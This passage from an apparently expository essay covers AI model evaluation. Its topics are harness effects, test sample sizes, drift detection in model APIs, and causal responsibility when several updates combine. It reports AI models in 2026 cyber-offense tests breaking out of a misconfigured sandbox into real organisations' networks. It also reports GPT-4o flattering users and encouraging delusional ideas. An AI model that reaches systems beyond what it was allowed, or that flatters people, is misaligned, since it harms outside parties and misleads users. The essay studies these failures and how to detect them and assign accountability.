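The harness can also affect some models more than others, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose model A scores 60% in one harness and 70% in another, while model B scores 50% and 80%. Both average 65%, but A does better in the first harness and B in the second. *SciWorkBench* (2026) reports an interaction among four models that ran scientific tasks in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, where neither harness was consistently better. How often the harness changes rankings depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates the agreement between rankings from different harnesses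 at 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lower estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58.

### What "the model's" ability means

A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with its harness and settings. ARC Prize prefers a minimal harness shared by all models, because this allows a fair comparison between companies and because ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should manage without special help. OpenAI prefers the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, because customers will use the model with those settings. Both choices are reasonable, because comparing companies and predicting what a customer will get require different tests.

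After Astra's launch, many reports mistakenly compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

Most of Astra's lead over Sol can be credited to the newer model, because the lead remains large when both keep their reasoning. In that condition, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra at least 96.7%, though on different sets of games. The claim that Astra can solve nearly every game holds only with OpenAI's context management. Low scores need the same care, because someone who tested Astra only at low effort in the Standard harness would have seen 17.5% and might have concluded that it couldn't solve the games, even though the same weights at the same effort could score 98%.

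## Can a shift be caught before release and traced to its cause?

A developer who keeps the harness and settings fixed can compare two versions of a model fairly, but a small difference disappears in the noise unless the test is large. Suppose an assistant completes 80% of its tasks and an update lowers that to 77%. The developer wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (its significance level). The number of tasks each version must attempt is then

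*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the power. The square brackets hold the random variation in pass-or-fail results. With rates of 0.80 and 0.77, *n* is about 2,940. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

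Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, the share that Anthropic initially misrouted in August 2025, and halves the success rate on them. The overall rate falls only from 80% to 79.68%, and the developer needs about 246,000 tasks per version to detect the drop.

Running both versions on the same tasks helps, because neither can then get the harder tasks by luck. Only the tasks on which the results differ now matter. If the old version alone succeeds on a share *b* of tasks and the new version alone on a share *c*, the number needed is

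*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²

The last column of the table assumes that the old and new versions get different results on 10% of tasks. For the three-point fall, this means that 6.5% of tasks are solved only by the old version and 3.5% only by the new one.

| Fall in success rate | Separate tasks, per version | Same tasks for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 77% | 2,940 | 860 |
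| 80% to 79% | 25,600 | 7,800 |
| 80% to 79.68% | 246,000 | 77,000 |

If the two versions' results were independent, they would differ on about 34% of tasks and there would be no saving.

Testing only the misrouted requests saves far more tests, because success on them falls from 80% to 40%, and roughly 20 tasks per group are enough to detect that drop. Splitting results by server, platform or type of session can therefore help more than adding thousands of tests, provided somebody thinks of the right split. But trying many splits makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent splits and no fault, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

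Adding test tasks does not reduce the variation that comes from retraining. If the standard deviation between seeds is one point, as Sanchez and colleagues assumed, a developer needs 7.84 × 2 ≈ 16 training runs of each version to tell whether an edit lowered the score by one point, even with unlimited test tasks. Few developers could afford that for a large model.

### How precise are real safety tests?

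Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, worked out how small a shift a test of ordinary size can detect. He asked small open models 30 questions, each worded six ways, to see whether they would decline more access or resources than a task needed. Different wordings of one question tend to get similar answers, so he treated the 180 prompts as 30 independent questions. For a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, the test could reliably detect a shift of about 3 percentage points. For models that gave it 85% or 63% of the time, the smallest detectable shift was about 6.5 to 11 points, because their answers varied more.

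A test of 35 harmful requests could detect only shifts of at least 11 to 23 percentage points. One model refused 87% of the requests before fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 79% afterwards. That drop could be chance or a real loss of safety that the test was too small to confirm. A finding of "no significant change" on such a test means little unless the developer also reports how large a change the test could have missed.

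Kaplan also ran every model twice and compared it with itself. Two of the 40 comparisons on the first set of questions showed an apparent change, about what we would expect from a 5% false-alarm rate. This check takes little effort, but few studies report it. He found that most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and only 2 to 16% from the language model that scored them, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better scorer.

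### Combinations nobody ran

Three changes that can each be on or off have 2³ = 8 possible combinations, and ten changes have 2¹⁰ = 1,024. At 2,940 tasks per combination, testing all 1,024 would take about three million tasks. Developers therefore tend to test each change by itself, which cannot show how two changes affect behaviour together.

Suppose a system completes 80% of tasks with neither of two changes, 79% with either one alone, and 70% with both. Reliably detecting the effect of either change alone takes about 25,600 test tasks per version, while detecting their combined effect takes only about 290. A developer can therefore find the harm easily by testing both changes together, but is very unlikely to find it by testing each one separately.

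Kaplan fine-tuned a model that can reason before it answers on 6,000 medical questions, three quarters of them with subtly harmful answers. With reasoning switched on, the model gave the desired answers on access and resources only 1.2 points less often than one trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, it gave them 30 points less often. In a model without the harmful training, switching reasoning off lowered the rate by only about 10 points. Testing the two changes separately would therefore have badly underestimated their combined effect. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so the combination is likely. Kaplan tested only one small reasoning model and spoiled its data on purpose, so the effect may differ in size in other systems.

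A developer can test every pair among ten changes, in all four on-off combinations, with six runs. The developer switches each change on in three of the first five runs, using a different trio of runs for each change, and switches everything off in the sixth. There are exactly ten such trios. Any two of them overlap, and neither contains the other, so every pair of changes has a run with both on, one with each on without the other, and one with both off. The six runs will expose a pair that makes the program crash, but they won't expose a three-point fall unless each run is large, and they don't cover every combination of three changes.

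The most useful single test runs the exact combination of parts about to be released. It shows whether the whole system is worse, but not which part caused the problem. It also misses combinations that arise later, when customers add their own prompts or resume a session after a break.

### What the tests leave out

A larger sample doesn't help when a test suite leaves out the behaviour that changed. OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update after good results on its tests, none of which measured sycophancy. An average can also hide a change in behaviour that the tests do measure. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour. Two shifted clearly, but the overall score did not. If one of seven equally weighted scores falls by 12 points and the rest stay the same, the average falls by 1.7 points.

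A test can mislead if it runs on a different version of the product from the one people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT on the website with the same models reached through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which researchers usually test. The study ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and two research assistants graded every reply. GPT-4o encouraged such ideas and flattered the user nearly twice as much through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and ran the other way, so researchers couldn't correct the API results by a fixed amount.

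### What outsiders can detect

Customers and researchers who cannot see a company's changes can still ask its model the same questions at different times and compare the answers. The best-known study of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have long since been replaced. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

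Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. The study's first version used 500 numbers, all of them prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version could do the task, and the March version scored higher because the original test contained only primes.

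Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and this revised test produced the figures of 84.0% and 51.1%. It does not settle the objection, because the two groups chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 82% of composite numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version probably recognised composites with small divisors and answered "prime" by default for the rest, which would fit both results. So GPT-4 did lose a useful ability to check small divisors between March and June, but the evidence that it could ever test for primes in general is poor.

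Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mostly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. After they removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. The model had become better at programming, but the change would still have broken the product of a company that fed its output straight into other software. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that users gain little from hearing that an ability still exists if their old prompts no longer bring it out.

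Kirgis and colleagues found a more recent reversal. In August 2025, one API model of GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in conversations about delusions. In October, under the same name, it showed far more helpful behaviour than harmful. The comparison covers only 14 opening prompts, and GPT-5 graded the replies, but a difference in procedure is an unlikely explanation because GPT-4o's results barely changed between the same two dates. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is practically useless when the tested product can change the next day. That conclusion is too broad, because this model's name ended in "latest", indicating that it might change. Still, the reversal shows that test results should include the date of testing.

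Such studies take too much work to repeat every day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) described a much cheaper method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent each service the single letter "x" and asked for a one-token reply and the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from request to request, so the researchers compared averages. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the method Gao and colleagues had used on Llama hosts, which compares whole answers.

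The researchers watched 189 services from ten companies for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two of the companies they asked about earlier suspected changes declined to give details, and two did not reply. Without confirmation, nobody can say how many of the 37 were real, although the researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the services they could reach on a large marketplace gave token probabilities. Their method doesn't need them. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so a service that used to alternate between two answers settles on one. They found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services within 23 days. One matched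 an entry in the host's public list of changes, which recorded that the host now sent requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

Both methods can raise an alarm about a change, but they cannot show whether it came from new weights or new chips, or whether it was an improvement or a regression. One of the 37 alarms probably reflected a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text. The methods might also miss a change that appears only late in a long conversation. Customers can best use them to decide when to run a slower and more expensive test.

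### Remedies before and during release

Customers can protect themselves from a vendor's updates by asking for a fixed version of the model, which engineers call pinning. The evidence that vendors keep such promises is mixed. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in 19 services run by OpenAI, including a dated version of GPT-4o that they followed from June to December 2025. Most of their alarms came from companies hosting open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. Pinning also doesn't prevent changes to the customer's own prompts and harness. It mostly postpones updates, because vendors retire old versions. In 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, which Narayanan and Kapoor complained about. When a pinned version is retired, the customer faces several changes at once and has missed any repairs made in the meantime.

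Line-by-line ablation of a prompt deletes one line at a time and reruns the tests. Detecting a three-point effect in a 40-line prompt takes 41 versions on about 860 tasks each, or some 35,000 runs. At the 5% level, about two harmless lines will appear to matter by chance. The method also misses duplicates. If one line asks for short answers and another sets a word limit, deleting either one alone may change nothing. Deleting lines in groups catches some of these cases but requires more runs. Anthropic's success with the Claude Code prompt is encouraging, but it came only after users had complained, and one case is weak evidence for using the method routinely.

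In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users first. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. Because the other 99% provide a large comparison group, the new version needs about half as many requests as it would in an even split. It reaches the 1,560 requests needed to detect a three-point fall in under four hours, and the 125,000 needed to detect the rare fault in about 12 days. Real releases take longer because requests from the same person are not independent.

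The calculation also works only if somebody can tell a success from a failure. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update gave a misleading result because users liked the flattery. The London mammography trial is a better example of the method because the researchers had a clear measure, the recall rate, and could compare it with a human reader's.

Continuous tests in production repeat a fixed set of questions after release, so they can catch faults that begin later, such as a bad routing change. Their main drawbacks are the cost of model calls and the number of false alarms. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year, so Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only after a jump of at least 12 standard deviations. They cite an earlier project that ran an ordinary benchmark on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. That amount is trivial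 for a company, but a benchmark of that kind would need to be much larger to detect a one-point fall.

Developers can also try to prevent regressions during training. In compatibility training, an error counts for more if the old model got that example right. The quantity that training makes small becomes

total errors + λ × new errors on old successes

where λ sets how much the developer cares about consistency. Take the lender from earlier, whose new model corrected 55 of the old one's 100 mistakes and made 45 new ones, for a total of 90. Suppose another candidate corrects 30 and makes 22, for a total of 92. Judged on accuracy alone, the first is better. With the penalty, the scores are 90 + 45λ and 92 + 22λ, so the second wins as soon as λ exceeds about 0.09. The lender gives up 0.2 points of accuracy and halves the number of people who are newly misjudged.

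This penalty acts directly on churn, but the developer must keep the old model's results to use it. It can't protect a behaviour that nobody recorded, and it may preserve behaviour that the developer would rather drop. For a chatbot, it is also hard to decide what counts as a success by the old model, because two quite different replies can both be good.

### Records of what was present

When a shift is missed before release, engineers need to know what the system consisted of at the time. Provenance is a record of the data, code, settings and people behind an output. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose extending such records across chains of systems, including those belonging to different organisations. A hospital could then trace a bad prediction to a faulty sensor and see which other decisions had used the same reading.

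Programmers can record how data moves through a system in two ways. They can write logging into each application, which keeps the records short but captures only what somebody planned to capture. Or they can have the operating system log every flow of data, including flows they didn't know about. The second way is better for finding hidden couplings. For example, it would reveal a fraud team that reads spam scores out of a log file, because reading the file moves data. But it produces enormous, complicated records that may contain sensitive information.

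Trusting the records is harder than storing them, because the company that keeps them may be the one at fault. Singh and colleagues note that good records can also clear a company of blame. They propose common standards and secure logging, but they did not test how often such records lead investigators to the right cause. The case for provenance therefore rests on argument, though the argument is strong. Outsiders with access to such records could have checked xAI's explanation of the July 2025 Grok incident.

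Even a perfect record does not identify the cause of a harmful answer. Suppose it lists a new prompt, a new compiler and a newer chip. Thousands of good answers probably have the same three entries. To learn whether the prompt mattered, an engineer has to run the system with the old prompt and everything else unchanged, and compare the results. The record lists what to restore for this experiment, but sometimes the experiment is no longer possible because the vendor has retired the model or the company has deleted the conversation.

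Because language models answer with some randomness, the experiment may also give only a probability. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer 3% of the time with the old prompt and 4% with the new one. Establishing that difference takes about 5,300 runs of each version. The engineer then knows that the new prompt increases harmful answers overall, but not which ones it caused. If the new prompt never prevented a harmful answer, about three of every four harmful answers under it would have happened anyway, so the chance that it was responsible for any particular one is about 25%. More testing of the same kind won't identify the ones it caused.

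## Who is responsible when several small changes combine?

Suppose a clinic has an assistant that answers patients' messages. For the next release, one team shortens the assistant's answers, another cuts how much of the conversation it can see, and another moves it to a cheaper model. The assistant would still tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance after any one of these changes, but not after two or more. The release includes all three, and a patient who needed that advice comes to harm.

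Under the usual legal test, an act causes a harm if the harm would not have happened but for that act. If the clinic had kept the longer answers, the other two changes would still have removed the warning. Reversing only the shorter history or only the cheaper model would not have restored it either. By this test none of the changes caused the harm, although the patient would have had the warning if none of them had been made. An engineer who looks for the fault by undoing one change at a time will also find none of the three teams responsible.

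### Three ways to count a cause

One repair is the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), under which a change is a cause if it belongs to a group of changes that is enough to do the harm but would not be if any member were removed. In the clinic case, each of the three pairs of changes is such a group. Each change belongs to two pairs, so all three count as causes. That fits common sense, but the test gives only a yes-or-no answer.

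The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that comes in degrees. An event's degree of responsibility is

1 / (*N* + 1)

where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different before the outcome depended on that event. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes was decisive and has a degree of 1. In the clinic, one other change would have to be missing before the shorter answers made the difference. *N* is therefore 1, and each of the three changes has a degree of 1/2.

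A third method uses the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a total among the members of a group. It considers every order in which the changes could ship one at a time, and assigns the harm in each order to the change that triggers it. There are six possible orders. The second change to ship always triggers the harm, and each change is second in two of the six orders, so each gets a share of 1/3.

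Each of the three halves in Chockler and Halpern's measure describes how close a single change came to being decisive. They are not shares of a whole, so they can add up to 1.5, just as the degrees of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6. Shapley shares always add up to the whole, so they are better suited to splitting a bill.

The table shows how both measures change when the facts vary slightly. A stands for the shorter answers, B for the shorter history and C for the cheaper model.

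| Situation | Causes by the but-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two changes do the harm, and all three ship | None | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| Any two do the harm, but only A and B ship | A and B | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| The harm needs A together with B or C, and all three ship | A | A 1, B and C 1/2 each | A 2/3, B and C 1/6 each |
| Any two do the harm, A and B ship as one update, and C ships separately | The joint update | Joint update 1, C 0 | Joint update 1, C 0 |

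When C ships as well as A and B, the degree of responsibility for A and B falls from 1 to 1/2, although the patient is no better off. A team can therefore be rated less responsible because a colleague was careless too, which makes the measure less attractive for judging people. The result is sensible for assessing fault tolerance, a use Chockler and Halpern suggest, because a low degree means that no single part is critical.

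The last row is more troubling. The patient's assistant is identical to the one in the first row, but because A and B share a release, C no longer makes any difference under either measure. Packaging two teams' work into one update has reduced the third team's responsibility from 1/2 to zero. Anyone applying these formulas first has to decide what counts as one change, because the formulas don't define this.

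They also have to decide how much detail to include about timing. Chockler and Halpern use an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Both children are causes in a causal model that records only who threw, but only Suzy is a cause in one that records whose rock hit. Her degree of responsibility is then 1 or 1/2, depending on which alternatives one considers. If the clinic had shipped its changes in January, February and March, the cheaper model could not have harmed a patient in February, but it would count equally with the other changes for a patient harmed in April. An incident report would need dates to distinguish the two cases.

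### What a team could have known

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew before acting. A person's degree of blame is their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

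Suppose the team that shortened the answers knew that any two of the changes would remove the warning, and thought each of the other two had an even chance of making it into the release. With probability 1/4 neither would ship and no harm would follow. With probability 1/2 exactly one would ship, and the shorter answers would be decisive. With probability 1/4 both would ship, for a degree of 1/2. The team's blame is

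1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8

Now suppose, more realistically, that nobody knew the changes affected each other. Each team then thought harm was impossible, so every team's degree of blame is 0.

Whether that result is right depends on what the teams should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without realising that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero if it is judged by what the doctor believed. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure, and the blame is high if it takes into account what that measurement would have revealed. The clinic's teams could have tested the complete release before shipping it. A few hundred trials can be enough to detect a combination that does much more damage than its parts, so "we could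 not have known" is a weak excuse for the clinic. It is a better excuse for a single team that had no access to the other teams' work.

Chockler and Halpern's measure has some support as a description of how people think. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on how people attribute responsibility to members of a group, including one in which players counted triangles. The measure predicted people's answers better than either a simple but-for test or a rule based on how far each player's count was from the truth. But these results describe how people attribute responsibility, and people may be wrong.

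None of these accounts settles who should answer for the patient's injury. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally. One team may have shortened the answers because patients couldn't follow the long ones, while another may have chosen the cheaper model only to save money. The formulas also assign responsibility to changes rather than to people, and a single change can involve an author, a reviewer and a manager who set the deadline.

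### Four barriers to accountability

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it easier for harm to occur without anyone answering for it, and she named four barriers to accountability. She held that a person is to blame only if they caused the harm and were at fault. Each barrier hides one of these conditions or lets people avoid the consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-authored, revised the list for machine learning.

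The barrier closest to the clinic's puzzle is *many hands*. Nissenbaum found it at four levels: no single person in a company makes all the decisions about a program, separate groups write its parts, the program relies on other programs, and the hardware can fail too. Machine learning adds the people who define the task, collect the data, pick the design and choose among the trained models. Companies also now build on downloaded models as well as borrowed code, and the developers of those models may have borrowed from others. Cooper and colleagues think the original developer could be partly to blame if it never stated what the model was suitable for. They regard tracing such harms as a hard but solvable technical problem, which is too optimistic for individual cases, given the evidence on rare faults and random answers.

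Nissenbaum used *bugs* to mean the habit of treating software errors as unavoidable. Programmers said that every large system has some, so nobody was to blame for a particular one. This is harder to dismiss as an excuse now than it was in 1996, because learned models make errors that nobody can remove entirely, and a perfect score usually makes people suspect that the model has memorised its test. But what counts as unavoidable changes as tools improve, so an error that no available test would have caught in one year may be negligence a few years later.

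*The computer as scapegoat* moves blame from people to the machine. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since a bullet plays a part in the death but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues describe a newer version that relies on statistics. Engineers show that a model for detecting tumours is 94% accurate, and it proves equally accurate in use. When it misses someone's tumour, they can reply that it is performing as expected. But someone decided that 94% was good enough, and someone may have chosen the random seed or the update that put this patient among the other 6%. Cooper and colleagues point out that a company can alternate between citing the average and calling the missed tumour a bug, switching whenever patients reject one of these excuses.

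The last barrier is *ownership without liability*, in which companies claim strong property rights in their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does, often in terms of service that users click through. In machine learning, trade secrecy can also keep outside auditors from examining a system. Cooper and colleagues add that companies sometimes blame users for misusing a product whose instructions were unclear, as in disputes over Tesla Autopilot accidents.

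These barriers can reinforce one another. For example, xAI kept the relevant code private, so outsiders could not tell whether its explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts described a bug or was an excuse. Singh and colleagues point out that people usually lose sight of data once it passes from one company to another, and in some cases can't even identify all the companies involved. An injured person needs to identify those companies before arguing about anyone's algorithm. According to Singh and colleagues, the law generally requires transparency about who took part and broadly what they did, rather than a full view of a system's inner workings.

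Knowing who caused what is only part of accountability. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between two parties. One must explain itself to the other, called the forum, which can question it, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. Setting up this relationship means deciding who answers to whom, for what and in which circumstances. The forum might be a court, a regulator or the injured person. The party that answers need not have caused the harm, and may be chosen because it can afford to pay or can explain what happened.

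When an update changes a model's errors, it is hard to decide to whom the developer is accountable. Suppose an update makes missed tumours more likely for everyone with a certain skin type, and one such patient's tumour goes undetected. The developer exposed the whole group to extra risk, but only this patient was injured. Cooper and colleagues leave open whether the developer owes an explanation to the group or to the patient. It seems reasonable that it owes the group an account of the added risk and owes the patient more, but the patient may be unable to show that the update caused the missed diagnosis.

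Engineers have weakened some of the barriers to accountability before. As Cooper and colleagues note, researchers came to expect developers to look for discrimination by learned models and correct it, rather than dismiss it as a bug or an inevitable result of biased data. This is encouraging, but a discriminatory pattern across thousands of decisions is easier to demonstrate than a rare interaction between three updates.

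### One contractor and four AI companies

In 2026 four leading AI companies and one of their contractors had to explain the same failure. Irregular is a company that AI developers hire to test how well their models can break into computer systems. In the tests in question, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on the network of a made-up company. The network was meant to be cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration left a connection open. From April onwards, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the systems of real organisations. (OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July was a separate case with a different cause.)

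Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of who did what. Anthropic wrote the prompt, which told the model that it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look. Irregular provided the test environment and, in one case, chose a fictional company name that matched a real website. Neither company knew that the environment had an open internet connection. Anthropic attributed this to a "misunderstanding" between the two and listed precautions that both had neglected: checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs while the tests ran, and reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

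The other companies said less about their own part. Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. According to Reuters' paraphrase in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026), Meta was investigating a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given a Meta model internet access. The direct quotes from Meta describe what the model did and compare it to earlier cases at other companies. OpenAI wrote that a "testing-environment misconfiguration" let its models reach the internet during Irregular's tests, which were meant to be isolated.

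Google learned of its three cases at the end of July and believed that they didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Its reason was that its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google confirmed the cases on 18 September, after a newspaper had reported them. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reproduces a statement by Heather Adkins, who leads security engineering at Google. She said that the company had made sure the three organisations knew and had worked with its partner on "the changes they've now made to their testing processes".

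| Company | Its own part, in its account | Irregular's part, in its account |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wrote the prompt; could have checked connections, logs and transcripts | Shared in the misunderstanding and could have made the same checks |
| Meta | Under investigation | Misconfigured the test (Reuters' paraphrase) |
| Google | Made sure the affected organisations knew; worked with Irregular on changes | Changed how it runs tests |

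Irregular's carefully worded *Addressing Recent Incidents* refers to a few interactions "in which internet access was unintentionally made available", without saying who made it available. In the headline of Johnson (2026), *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, the company blames "human oversight", which could mean a slip or a lack of supervision, by either side. Earlier in August, Irregular had declined to tell Martin whether any other clients had the same problem (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts found important questions unanswered in the later account, which still gave no total number of incidents.

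The companies also describe the discovery differently. Irregular said in September that the cases were all one issue and that it had disclosed them to the developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Anthropic says it found its own cases on 23 and 24 July by searching 141,006 test runs, and notified Irregular on 27 July. These accounts could both be true if Irregular then investigated and told its other clients before the end of the month. On Anthropic's dates, though, Irregular learned of the problem from a customer. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and counted four such evaluations, all built by the same partner.

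Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that because these events share a cause, one misconfigured environment, they are about managing a supplier. If four companies had separately lost control of their models, the events would be about what models can do. Constantin seems right about the open connection, but managing a supplier is the customer's job, so the four AI companies still bear some responsibility. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, and the company looked for such cases only in July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

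The causal problem here is the reverse of the clinic's. If the connection had been closed, no model could have reached an outside organisation through it. Either Anthropic or Irregular would probably have found it open by checking it before Anthropic's tests. Both failures to check therefore count as causes under the but-for test, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Each company can truthfully say that the other could have prevented the harm by itself.

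Knowing what the two parties agreed about who had to seal the environment would help to decide between them. Anthropic doesn't say in its post which of them had taken on that task, and the word "misunderstanding" suggests that each may have relied on the other. The companies giving these accounts also have interests to protect. Anthropic classed its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training, which favours its main product even though it accepts fault for its procedures. It was arranging a review by METR, an independent evaluator with access to all the transcripts, which could test that classification.

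Misconfiguration makes responsibility even harder to assign because nobody chose the setting. OpenAI's post also describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which deliberately switched on internet access to make the tests realistic. In that case, the institute clearly made the decision, though people can disagree about whether it was wise.

### Can whoever ships a system simply answer for it?

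Someone could reply that this overstates the difficulty, because the patient dealt with a clinic rather than with three engineering teams. The clinic chose to offer the assistant to the public and could have kept the old version. If the clinic answers for the assistant whatever went wrong inside it, nobody needs to divide responsibility among the changes before helping the patient. The clinic can do that later with its staff and suppliers.

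A strength of this approach is that it completely solves the original puzzle when one organisation made all three changes, because how much each contributed is then an internal matter. Companies have also shown that they can take responsibility without first dividing it. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update and publicly explained what had happened, although it never measured how much each change had contributed. Anthropic promised to fix its part of the testing process as if it were solely responsible, without waiting for agreement with Irregular. That promise covered repairs but did not settle who should compensate the affected organisations. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for many harms that many people contribute to. They argue that without it, victims bear losses that everyone else attributes to bad luck.

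Unlike the reply, the proposal would place liability on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which isn't always the company that ships the product. If a vendor updates a rented model, a small clinic may have no warning, no access to the weights and no way to restore the old version. Making the clinic pay for the vendor's change seems unfair, like blaming a tenant for the building's wiring.

A defender can answer that making the clinic pay doesn't mean blaming it. The clinic chose to rely on a model that could change without notice, and it can insure against the risk, charge for it or recover the money from the vendor. This is a good answer for a large company, but whether a small one can recover the money depends on a contract that the vendor probably wrote. Nissenbaum's fourth barrier is that such contracts tend to disclaim liability. The clinic would then bear the cost because it had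 the least bargaining power.

The rule could also weaken the vendor's reasons to be careful. Suppose the vendor can spend $10,000 on a check that cuts the chance of a $100,000 harm from 20% to 5%. The check reduces the expected loss by $15,000, so it is worth doing. A vendor that has to pay for the whole harm will run it, but one that pays nothing has no financial reason to. If the vendor, the clinic and a hosting company split every loss equally, as the Shapley value would suggest in the three-change example, the check saves the vendor only $5,000, which is less than it costs. A division of losses that seems fair after the harm can therefore discourage precautions.

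The clinic could pay the vendor to run the check or require it in the contract, but a hidden coupling keeps the clinic from knowing what to ask for. AI companies are better placed to know what to ask of a contractor such as Irregular, and Anthropic announced stricter checks on its vendors. Even so, one precaution by the contractor would have protected all four customers, while each customer's own check would have protected only that customer. Making the contractor solely responsible would also be a mistake, because a second check is valuable. If each side independently misses an open connection 10% of the time, both miss it only 1% of the time. That benefit disappears if one side stops looking because the other will answer for the result.

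The reply also doesn't cover these tests, because nobody had shipped anything. Irregular was testing models partly so that developers could decide whether and how to release them. A rule that holds "whoever ships" responsible would have to name either the model's developer or the company that ran the test, and their shares of responsibility are already in dispute. The outside organisations had no dealings with either company. For them, it would be simplest if each company had to answer in full and the two then settled the division between themselves.

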